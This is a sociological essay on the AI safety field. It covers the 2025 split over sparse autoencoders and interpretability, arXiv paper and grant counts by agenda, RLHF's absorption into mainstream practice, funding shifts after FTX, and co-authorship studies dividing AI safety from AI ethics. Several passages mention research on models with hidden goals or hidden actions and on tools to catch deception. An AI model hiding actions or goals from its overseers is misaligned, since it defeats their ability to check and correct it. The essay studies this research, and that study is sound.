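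The people closest to the dispute were friendlier. Nanda and Lindsey commented on drafts of the OpenAI researcher's reply, and DeepMind's team called full reverse engineering one reasonable bet among several. The two sides also didn't divide by employer. DeepMind's team used an experiment by Anthropic's Lindsey as its example of pragmatic work, while the OpenAI researcher counted Anthropic's circuit tracing as ambitious. Within weeks, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gave the new agenda its own entry, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time staff. Olah co-authored one of the papers it lists, about finding a hidden goal in a model.

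### After the division

Researchers still studied SAEs in 2026, but they also tried to describe a model's activity in ordinary language. An SAE produces features that somebody still has to name, while Anthropic's natural language autoencoders put the activity into words directly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objected that nobody could trace an explanation back to the part of the activity that prompted it, and that the system might invent thoughts the model never had, which would be a serious fault in a tool for catching deception. An Oxford group's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) cites the limits of SAEs as a reason to question and edit models in natural language, but warns that a model's own explanations are unreliable without checks on its internals.

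The same critic thought the pragmatic approach was unfair to interpretability. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, yet researchers now had to outperform less demanding methods that ignored those internals. The critic expected work to survive if it scored well, whether or not it explained anything. DeepMind's team could reply that a correct prediction counts as a practical result, so a project aimed at understanding can pass the test too.

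The more ambitious aim has also gained commercial support. The startup Goodfire hopes to turn AI from something powerful but unreliable into something that engineers design intentionally. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. A company founded on that hope has an obvious stake in it, but it can also employ people to do the work if larger companies lose interest.

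The 2025 tests also seem to have changed what researchers expect of an SAE paper. In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used SAE features to classify texts by topic and emotion, and compared the results with those of classifiers trained on the model's raw activity and on randomly chosen features. Kantamneni and colleagues had asked for comparisons of this kind.

### Bandwagon, split or correction

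Researchers seem to have taken up SAEs in 2023 and 2024 partly because others had. Anthropic's prestige drew attention to them, and many researchers improved reconstructions before anyone had shown that better reconstructions were useful. But superposition was a real obstacle, and people had good reason to try a new tool on it.

The best explanation for what happened to SAEs in 2025 is that researchers changed course because of the evidence. The bad results came first, and researchers who had built SAEs acted on their own findings even though they had hoped for better ones. If social position had mattered most, they would have had good reason to keep quiet or blame the tests.

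It explains the December split less well. No experiment had shown that full reverse engineering was impossible, and the OpenAI researcher remained hopeful despite the bad SAE results. The two sides differed mainly over how long to pursue an aim without practical results. DeepMind's team gave special weight to the possibility of human-level AI within two to five years, while one defender of the ambitious approach had in mind ten years of work, perhaps with AI doing much of it.

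This partly fits Collins's prediction that a group will split when its support grows. Several large companies employed interpretability researchers, and Nanda, who had co-written early Anthropic papers with Olah, was now calling on others to follow a different programme. But his team attributed the change to disappointment, and the two sides still helped each other. Under the field maps' counting rule, pragmatic and ambitious interpretability are still one position, because neither side rejects the other's premises. Their supporters disagree about how to divide the effort, but each side wants the other's work to continue.

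Tracking individual careers would help to separate these explanations. If researchers dropped SAEs soon after seeing the tests, wherever they worked, the evidence probably persuaded them. If they continued until Anthropic or DeepMind changed direction, they were more likely following those labs. If the field split, the two sides would in later years stop writing papers together, train separate groups of students and criticize each other more harshly.

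A success for the ambitious side would best show why DeepMind's team changed direction in 2025. Suppose someone found a small, complete circuit behind a dangerous behaviour in a large commercial model, and used it to predict failures that simpler methods had missed. The team has promised to welcome any complex method that demonstrably works. Its change of direction would look like a response to evidence if its members then returned to reverse engineering, and more like the founding of a school of thought if they found reasons to dismiss the result.

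## Records of papers, grants and organizations: which agendas grow, are absorbed or fade

Comparing how interpretability and other agendas fared over the same years requires records of who founded what, who paid for it and how many papers came out for each agenda. The fullest collection is the genealogy's table of 323 events, which runs from 2005 to the middle of 2026. It covers 129 actors, such as companies, institutes and funders, and 18 directions, which include policy work as well as research agendas. Its compiler found that a direction can grow, fade or be absorbed by mainstream machine learning. Faded and absorbed agendas look the same in a count of surviving schools, so telling them apart requires these records.

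### How the compiler collected the records

Each row of the table describes one event, such as a founding, a publication, a grant or a closure. It gives the year, the actor, the direction, any sum of money, a source, and the compiler's confidence in the entry. The compiler relied mostly on later histories for the early years, but went through original announcements several times for 2024 and 2025. Even without the grants, the table therefore has 9 events for 2005–2013 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026. The compiler warns that these counts reflect how much people collected more than how much happened.

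The genealogy lists only nine events for 2005–2013, which weakens one of its main findings, that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in that period to 6% in the latest one. The 67% represents six events, and it would drop to 50% if the compiler had found three more experiments from those years.

The compiler took many research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from the Shallow Review, so the genealogy is not independent evidence for the review's findings. The review is also not independent of the field's main donor, because Arb Research produced it with money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

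The compiler counted papers by searching arXiv titles and abstracts for phrases associated with each of 23 directions. Synonyms added over time raised the counts without any change in the field. To correct the counts, the compiler later dropped the bare word "interpretability", which had matched papers from all over machine learning, and the interpretability count fell severalfold. The compiler also ran one combined search for phrases specific to safety, which counts each paper only once.

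The dates of the main events are more reliable than the counts. Official statements confirm when the Future of Humanity Institute closed and when the government institutes and Open Philanthropy changed their names. MIRI is an exception, because the genealogy dates it from 2005, when it supposedly turned to AI risk, but MIRI's own history indicates an earlier date.

### More interpretability papers, but no larger share

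Interpretability is the compiler's main example of growth. The annual counts are:

| Year | Interpretability | RLHF and related methods | Combined safety search | Interpretability as % of combined search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 | 17% |

Between 2021 and 2025, the number of interpretability papers grew 9.5 times, from 69 to 657, while the number of safety papers as a whole grew 10.9 times, from 351 to 3,813. The ratio of interpretability papers to all safety papers therefore fell from about 20% to about 17%. It was lowest in 2024, when enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was high, and rose in 2025, when they did badly in tests. The disappointing results evidently did not stop people from publishing, though some of the new papers were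 critical.

These percentages are not true shares, because the two searches used different terms. The interpretability search included terms such as "sparse autoencoder" and "probing", so it would match a paper that uses probes to study how a model handles grammar, even if that paper contained none of the safety phrases. The ratio is a fair guide to change over time only if such papers remained about the same proportion of the total. That proportion may have changed, since established language-processing researchers were adopting the mechanistic label in these years.

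Other counts differ a great deal. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, by a newcomer, began with about 350 known papers and collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude then read those it confidently classified as safety research, which produced a database of close to 4,000 papers, about half the 7,672 that the genealogy's combined search found for 2021–2025 alone. When a reader suggested further sources, the newcomer discovered that the database had nothing from Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits essay, the founding document of mechanistic interpretability. The newcomer also suspected that most of the papers were not substantive, because academics gain by publishing novel work whether or not it makes a catastrophe less likely.

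Interpretability accounts for 28% of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, more than any other subject. Control, which the genealogy also lists as growing, accounts for only nine. It may still be growing outside these conferences, since several companies and Britain's AI institute have taken it up.

The evaluations agenda grew mostly in funding. The genealogy lists no grants for it before 2024 and about $97 million since then. More than half of that is the budgets of two government institutes, C$50 million over five years in Canada and A$29.9 million over four years in Australia. The compiler credited both budgets entirely to evaluations, although such institutes do other work and had not yet spent most of the money. Evaluations did gain rich new supporters, but the $97 million is a poor estimate of what researchers received.

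### How RLHF became ordinary practice

Researchers once treated the methods behind RLHF as a safety subject. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, made reward learning one of its three areas, alongside interpretability. It defined reward learning as the search for better ways to convey human goals to machine-learning systems where no simple measure captures what people want.

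The number of papers on RLHF and related methods rose about 71-fold, from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Most of the rise came soon after the release of ChatGPT. By 2025, RLHF papers were increasing by 76% a year, almost the same rate as safety papers in general. The genealogy's last event for this agenda, which its compiler calls reward modelling, dates from 2017, so a reader who had only the list of events would conclude that the agenda ended that year.

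The figures exaggerate the growth of safety research on RLHF. The search also covered direct preference optimization, a 2023 technique that trains a model on people's comparisons without building a second model to predict them. Many researchers use both methods simply to make chatbots more helpful. This use is also the best evidence that the agenda has been absorbed, since an agenda becomes ordinary practice when people adopt its methods without sharing the worry that inspired them.

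In Collins's terms, RLHF behaved more like a discovery in a science than a school in philosophy. Companies had a practical reason to use it, so it did not need successors to defend it. Its growth also fits the prediction, based on Muehlhauser's reading of neoliberalism, that agendas useful to wealthy backers will grow faster. RLHF turned a program that continued text into a product people would pay for, and papers on it multiplied more than seven times as fast as papers on interpretability. But RLHF also worked, and outsiders could apply it without learning much about alignment. Either its technical success or its commercial value would have produced the same growth in papers, so the paper counts cannot separate the two explanations.

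Mainstream machine learning absorbed RLHF but left scalable oversight researchers to work out how to supervise work that people cannot judge. The genealogy's compiler asks who will keep track of where a method fails once it no longer counts as a safety topic. The annual reviews help, since they give iterative alignment its own entry and name its critics, but the many people who only use RLHF have little reason to read them.

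The compiler also counts value learning as absorbed because its separate events stop by 2021. This is less convincing, because RLHF took over only one part of value learning, training on people's judgements. Assistance games, another part, have not become standard in the same way.

Researchers with no identifiable link to a safety organization or funder now write most safety papers, whatever the method. In the count of conference papers, five of the nine from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 (about 16%) in 2026. Safety organizations publish more each year, but people elsewhere in machine learning account for most of the growth.

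### What faded, and what only moved

Agent foundations is the compiler's clearest case of an agenda fading. Recorded events become rare after 2021, and the only one in 2024 is MIRI's departure for policy work. Paper counts cannot show a decline, because few arXiv papers used the phrase "agent foundations" before 2024, even though the research is much older. Agent foundations has lost its central place in the field, but it is harder to tell whether people do less of it than before, because much of the work appears on forums.

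The compiler also counts early macrostrategy as faded. This was the broad study of humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that could end them, and its best-known home was Oxford. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes the institute as the centre that gave the world the concept of existential risk. According to the institute's closing statement, it opened in 2005 for an initial three years and lasted 19. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

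This is the institute's account, and the faculty may have had reasons that the statement omits. Sandberg (2024) wrote a longer insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he called an epitaph and warned was not unbiased. Still, the sequence supports Collins's claim that schools disappear when they lose their support, whatever their critics say. The case also shows that a school's material base includes more than money, since a donor could not have rescued an institute whose university would not let it raise funds.

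The institute's ideas fared better than the institute itself. In its statement, it claims that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres now pursue topics that it had sustained on the margins of one philosophy department. The institute has an interest in saying so, but its publication list gives the claim some support. The list includes Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, and governance later became the largest group in the genealogy, with 26 of the 82 events since 2024. The compiler records macrostrategy as fading and governance as growing, though some of that growth came from people and questions that had left macrostrategy. Griffith and Mullins would call this the dispersal of a cluster.

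### From one donor to several kinds of money

Coefficient Giving (2025) says it began supporting AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Nearly all its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In the genealogy, its annual spending on technical safety rises from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaks at $81.7 million in 2021. A single $30 million grant to OpenAI makes up most of the 2017 total, so a jump in spending does not necessarily mean a lot of new research.

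A second large donor appeared in February 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund. The fund planned to give away about $160 million, and the genealogy lists $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November. The same day, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) relayed a Reuters report that some grantees never received what FTX had promised, while others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

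*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organizations. An investment in Anthropic accounts for $500 million of this, and the rest is close to the $30 million that the fund had set aside for AI safety.

FTX's collapse is the closest these records come to a natural experiment, because the money disappeared for reasons unrelated to the merits of any agenda. Collins would expect the groups that lost support to merge. But other donors soon gave more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund raised its giving from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, an increase larger than all of FTX's named grants combined. The greater loss was the money people had expected in later years. That loss may have stopped some groups from forming, which the genealogy cannot show.

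Governments and investors entered on a large scale from 2023. Adding up the genealogy's entries by type gives these totals for the whole period:

| Type of money | Recorded amount | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | $415 million | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Government grants and budgets | $339 million | Britain's AI institute, Britain's research agency ARIA |
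| Corporate grants | $9 million | AI Safety Fund |
| Venture capital, counted separately | $268 million | Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Goodfire |
| AI companies' own safety teams | Not recorded | |

The grants and budgets are about as concentrated as if seven equal funders had provided them, by the formula used earlier for agendas. A field with several backers is safer than one with a single donor, and ARIA's $74 million programme on AI with mathematical guarantees has given at least one small agenda its own source of funding. The compiler's statement that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 can be true only of yearly amounts, since philanthropy is still ahead in total. The statement also compares different kinds of spending, because Britain's £100 million was a budget for building an institute, while a charity's grant usually goes to researchers outside the charity.

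Even the philanthropic figures are uncertain. For 2024, the genealogy gives about $28 million for Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants but notes that the funder put the figure at about $50 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates $63.6 million for AI safety as a whole. The *Overview* also lists $13.2 million for AI safety from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year, out of $19.9 million for all causes, while the genealogy counts $24 million. The genealogy also omits some donors, including Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* mentions larger grants from that fund.

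Most of the venture capital went to companies that protect AI systems from attackers, which is a form of safety but has little to do with alignment. Goodfire's $50 million is the exception, and it undermines one of the genealogy's most striking results.

### Is interpretability short of money?

The genealogy compares each research direction's papers with the number its grants would predict at the field's average rate. Interpretability has 37 times as many papers as its $1.04 million in recorded grants would predict, which suggests that funders had neglected a popular agenda.

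Investment in Goodfire alone is almost 50 times as large as those grants. If it counted as money for interpretability, the ratio would fall from 37 to below 1, and interpretability would seem slightly overfunded. Counting all of it would not be quite right either, since Goodfire will spend part of it on products. But because one company's fundraising can reverse the result, the ratio is no basis for deciding where to give money.

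Staff numbers also support this. The Shallow Reviews estimate that more than 100 people work on interpretability, and $1.04 million would have given each of them a single payment of about $10,000. They clearly had other funding, mainly from AI companies. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mentioned millions of dollars in charitable grants for mechanistic interpretability, so the genealogy may have missed some of these too.

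Grants are also hard to classify because funders often support organizations, while the compiler had to assign each grant to a direction. Redwood Research received about $32 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX between 2021 and 2023, and the genealogy counts it as money for control. Redwood had worked out its control agenda by 2023, but more than $26 million of the money arrived before that year. Funders were backing a group of researchers who had yet to settle on the work that made them known, so the figures misleadingly make control look like an agenda that had money before it had papers.

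Nobody has good figures for what AI companies spend on safety. A rough table accompanying the *Overview* puts it at $30 million a year, without explanation. Arb Research later estimated that more than 500 people were working on iterative alignment alone. Divided among them, $30 million would come to less than $60,000 each, well below what such people earn. Comparing agendas by their grants will therefore understate spending on those that companies fund.

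### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Companies also provide computing power, which grants rarely cover. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to study how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered it.

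Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that week that OpenAI had dissolved their team and planned to fold its work into other research. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left, including Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

Leike was complaining about his employer's priorities, and his agenda had not lost out to a rival. The team's fate shows that a company's public support for an agenda guarantees little. If OpenAI had kept its promise, scalable oversight might have had more resources than any other agenda in the field. The genealogy's totals leave out both the promise and the failure to keep it, because the compiler could not put a price on the computing power.

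The agenda survived the loss. Several companies and nonprofits still had groups working on scalable oversight in 2025, and OpenAI continued related research. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a training method that made models about 30 times less likely to take hidden actions, though it did not eliminate them. Researchers with skills that several rich companies want can usually move, while philosophers who lose their only patron may have nowhere else to go.

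### New names in 2025

Only two of the three name changes in 2025 fit the compiler's view that the word "safety" was disappearing from the field. The third organization, Open Philanthropy, became Coefficient Giving and never had the word in its name. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that people confused the organization with better-known ones and assumed it worked only for Good Ventures. In 2024 it had directed more than $100 million from other donors, and it was turning its programmes into funds that any donor could join. The announcement still described its grants as support for AI safety and security.

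The British institute deliberately dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published on 14 February, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse. But Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start.

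In Britain, the institute's new name seems to have changed how the government justified the work more than which technical questions researchers could study. The name would have excluded alignment research if "security" meant only protection from criminals and hostile states. But ten days after the change, a minister told members of Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute also finances the Alignment Project, which gives grants for alignment research.

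The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome. It would still look for hidden malicious behaviour, but the statement mentions this in connection with adversaries' systems. Evaluations fit these tasks better than research on whether an American company's future model might deceive its makers, because nobody can yet demonstrate that risk in the way the statement requires.

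In December the governments' joint body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members had formed it a year earlier.

Frickel and Gross would expect growth to follow such a change in presentation, but evaluations had already received most of their new government money before the institutes changed their names. The new names may instead explain why the institutes survived under governments that disliked the old label. A proper test would track whether evaluations of misalignment increase, hold steady or disappear in the institutes' published research under the new names.

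### Whether growth brought splitting

The genealogy lists 24 new organizations in 2024, which seems to support Collins's prediction that a group will split when its support grows. The number fell to 7 in 2025.

Both figures are less informative than they look. The compiler found many of the new organizations through an analysis from September 2025, which was too early to include everything founded that year. The genealogy lists no foundings for the first half of 2026, more likely because collection was incomplete than because foundings suddenly stopped. Even the record is doubtful, since the September analysis lists 14 technical groups from 2022 and 15 from 2024.

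It is also unclear how much support grew. The itemized grants in the genealogy rise from about $59 million in 2020 and 2021 combined to $242 million in the next two years, but they clearly miss much of the earlier money. Open Philanthropy alone gave $81.7 million for technical safety in 2021, according to its annual totals, and about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. Total support probably increased once governments joined in, but by less than a factor of four.

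Even if the growth in money and the wave of foundings were both real, Collins's theory would still require the new groups to disagree with the old ones. Many of the groups founded in 2024 had one to five employees and a narrow specialty. Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Tilde, Simplex and Decode Research all worked on interpretability, and Palisade Research, Gray Swan and Virtue AI worked on security and evaluations. A startup can sell a tool for inspecting models without rejecting the premises of the laboratory where its founders learned the method. These foundings resemble an industry dividing up its work more than the German Idealists splitting into camps.

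Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, which opened in June 2025, comes closer to a distinct position. It aims to build a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and can oversee systems that do, an implicit criticism of companies racing to build autonomous agents. But Bengio was already one of the most famous people in AI when he turned to safety, and he had not broken away from an earlier safety group. Researchers looking for the kind of split Collins describes would need to know where each new organization's founders had worked before and whether they later criticized their former colleagues.

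## Co-authorship studies: the division between AI safety and AI ethics

Joint papers show who has worked with whom better than lists of new organizations do. Researchers have used them to study a division at the edge of the field, between AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics studies the harm that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers who label training data. If safety and ethics are rival schools in Collins's sense, their members should know one another's work well and often come from the same circles.

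In a co-authorship network, a tie joins any two researchers who have written a paper together. If Ann has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ann is two steps from Carla. When two communities are divided, few ties join them, and the routes from one to the other are longer. In network research, homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group.

Co-authorship measures how separate two communities are, not why they are separate. The separation need not come from hostility, since people seldom write papers with colleagues who use different methods or attend different conferences. Two people who argue every week may also never write a paper together.

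### How Roytburg and Miller measured the division

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

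Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by its terms. Of the papers, 2,874 had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms, and 609 had both. They likewise scored each author by the terms in all of that author's papers, and built the author network from the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

In this network, 83.1% of ties joined authors on the same side. Random pairing would have produced about half, because the two sides had similar numbers of ties. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, this share rose to 90.7%, so some of those authors had been linking the two sides.

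They also calculated how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors could connect:

| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To see what chance would produce, they kept every tie in place and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. Five steps then connected 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 16.9% in the real network.

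### Reading the tables critically

The table only partly supports the idea of two closed camps. Within five steps, an ethics author was more likely to reach a given safety author than another ethics author. Safety authors were better connected, which raises the average for pairs within a group. By seven steps, safety–ethics pairs were only one percentage point below that average, which could be due to chance.

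The study's most striking claim is that cooperation between the two sides depends on a few people. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain between each safety author and each ethics author, then measured how many of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. They compared the result with two artificial networks, one with shuffled labels and one in which they had also changed who was tied to whom, while leaving each author with the same number of ties:

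| Authors removed | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Most of the 88.1% is unrelated to the division between safety and ethics. In almost any scientific network, a few prolific people lie on most of the short routes, and here they carried 86.4% even when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Roytburg and Miller also argue that the real network is unusually fragile because its connectivity falls much faster than in the artificial networks when the top authors are removed. But in their figures the share fell least in the real network, by 37 points, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with changed ties. A smaller error, still in the version published in July 2026, is that the abstract attributes the concentration to the top 5% of papers, although the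 table ranks authors.

The study defines a pure safety author as someone who has written only papers with safety terms, and a pure ethics author as someone who has written only papers with ethics terms. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written any of these papers together, because the paper would have disqualified at least one of them. Yet about one tie in six crosses the divide, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some authors with mixed records to one side or the other. They don't explain how, and such authors make up 51% of the network. The 83.1% is therefore not the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, although they describe it that way.

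The method also makes co-authors look alike. A paper that two people wrote together helps determine both their labels, so the labels will often match even if their other work differs. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. A fairer test would label each author using only papers the two didn't write together.

Each side's vocabulary also affected how papers were labelled. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about how to explain a bank's lending decisions could be labelled differently. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords selected many papers that didn't belong. The language model removed most of these, and its decisions matched those of human readers in more than 90% of 120 cases, but the keywords still determined which papers counted as safety and which as ethics.

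The study leaves out forum posts, as well as preprints, because preprints have not been peer reviewed and may duplicate conference papers. It therefore misses much of the work on agent foundations and many of the people who argue most about extinction. Adding forum posts would probably widen the gap between safety and ethics, since few ethics researchers write on the forums, but the effect of adding preprints is harder to guess. The twelve conferences include two devoted largely to AI ethics, which supplied 1,349 of the papers, but no safety conference of similar size.

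Roytburg and Miller also did not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of neighbouring subjects, so their study cannot show that the separation is unusual. Specialists in computer vision and machine translation, for example, might be just as separate. The study is still good evidence that most safety and ethics researchers collaborate mainly with people who share their vocabulary.

### Distraction and vagueness

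Roytburg and Miller connect the separation to two long-standing complaints. One, from critics of AI safety, is that it distracts people from harm that is already happening. They argue that talent, money and attention are limited, so spending them on a speculative catastrophe means asking people whom AI systems mistreat today to wait. Snoswell (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, argued that Silicon Valley's interest in alignment misses real harm from bias, misuse and the exploitation of labour. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* goes further, questioning whether alignment research serves even its stated purpose, since much of it helps companies build products that people will pay for.

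Safety researchers can reply that a catastrophe may be neither unlikely nor distant. Krueger dislikes the old contrast between "short-term" and "long-term" safety because it assumes that extinction risk is far off. Safety researchers can also deny that safety and ethics compete. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction risk, noted that many of its principles had present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, and considered this an advantage because it could lead to collaboration. It did not ask readers to accept that extinction was likely or that preventing it should override other priorities.

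Safety research distracts from present harm only if the money or attention it receives would otherwise have gone to that harm. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction might otherwise fund research on pandemics, not on hiring software. The two causes are more likely to compete for a legislator's time. Co-authorship data can't settle either case, because they don't show where the money or attention would otherwise have gone.

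Critics of AI ethics complain that engineers can't act on it. A demand for justice or inclusion may be right, but a programmer can't tell from it what to change in a model. Ethics researchers answer that asking for a precise objective skips the question of whose values it should express. They also propose remedies outside the model, such as independent audits and a say for the people it affects. Some of their work is technical, including methods of detecting bias and mathematical studies of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The complaint is fairer when aimed at broad criticism of institutions than at this technical work.

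Engineers can also cause harm by leaving such questions out. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compares safety and ethics papers, cites a finding that methods of making language models less toxic had biased their predictions against marginalized groups. A safety team might have considered these methods successful.

Money contributes to the division between AI safety and AI ethics. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought that IASEAI, an association founded to bring the two communities together, still leaned toward safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought its attempts to bridge the divide were superficial. But *Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns against attributing the whole divide to financial interest and competition. People in both communities had reasons for their priorities before there was much money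 to compete for.

### Studies that find common ground

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, questioned whether AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched two large databases of published research for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and added others by following references from influential papers. After reading the results, they kept 383 papers and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when a picture is slightly corrupted. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers that directly discussed extinction.

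They concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like work on aircraft or medicines. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh argued that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, they may overlook engineers who are repairing today's systems, and lawmakers may dismiss the subject as science fiction.

The result depends heavily on the search. The word "robust" brings in many papers on reliable classifiers by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The databases leave out forum posts and most preprints, which discuss extinction more, and the search ended in November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. Their study shows that a broad body of research fits the name "AI safety", but not that its authors form one community.

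The same two researchers then compared safety directly with ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They used 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 from two ethics conferences, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. From these scores they sorted the papers into four groups:

| Relation to the other field | Papers |
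|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: its concerns appear alongside the paper's own, without much engagement | 72 |
| Critical bridging: real engagement and an attempt to combine ideas | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: rejection of its way of seeing the problem | 32 |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also counts a paper on blurry photographs as disengaged if it has no reason to mention ethics. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figure is less independent.

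Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics. One explanation may be that ethics researchers feel overshadowed by a richer rival, which would fit Collins's theory. A simpler explanation is that ethics conferences accept critical essays, whereas machine-learning conferences mostly accept experimental papers.

The two fields engage with each other most often over whose values an AI system should follow. About 30% of both bridging and confrontational papers discussed moral reasoning as a way of reducing harm, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Some of the bridging and confrontational papers used a safety technique, such as learning from human feedback, to address an ethical question. Others argued that people's values conflict too much for a developer to combine into one target. None of the bridging papers covered resistance to attacks and corrupted inputs, compared with a fifth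 of the disengaged papers.

Researchers in both fields also complain that benchmarks often fail to measure what their makers claim, but few people build on this common ground. Ethics researchers ask whether a test captures a model's effect on the people who use it, and safety researchers ask whether a method that seems to detect truthfulness has only detected the word "not". The two fields could develop a shared account of what a test can prove without first agreeing on the risk of human extinction.

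### Arguing over who belongs

Some of these studies are also part of the dispute, because defining AI safety broadly or narrowly means deciding whose work counts. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary work. He was writing about scientists who describe science to the public in ways that separate it from some other activity, often to gain authority or money or to protect their independence.

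Gieryn's main example was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted more public support for science. Tyndall called science practical and based on observed facts when he compared it with religion, but theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn didn't accuse him of dishonesty, because science has all these qualities and Tyndall chose the ones that suited each comparison.

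Gieryn expected boundary work when a profession wants to expand into others' territory, exclude rivals, or avoid outside control. He thought specialties within a science would use the same tactics against one another.

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but researchers with no interest in extinction then began using the term too. When Krueger joined Britain's AI institute as a research director, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. Krueger says people had popularized "existential safety" to resist this dilution.

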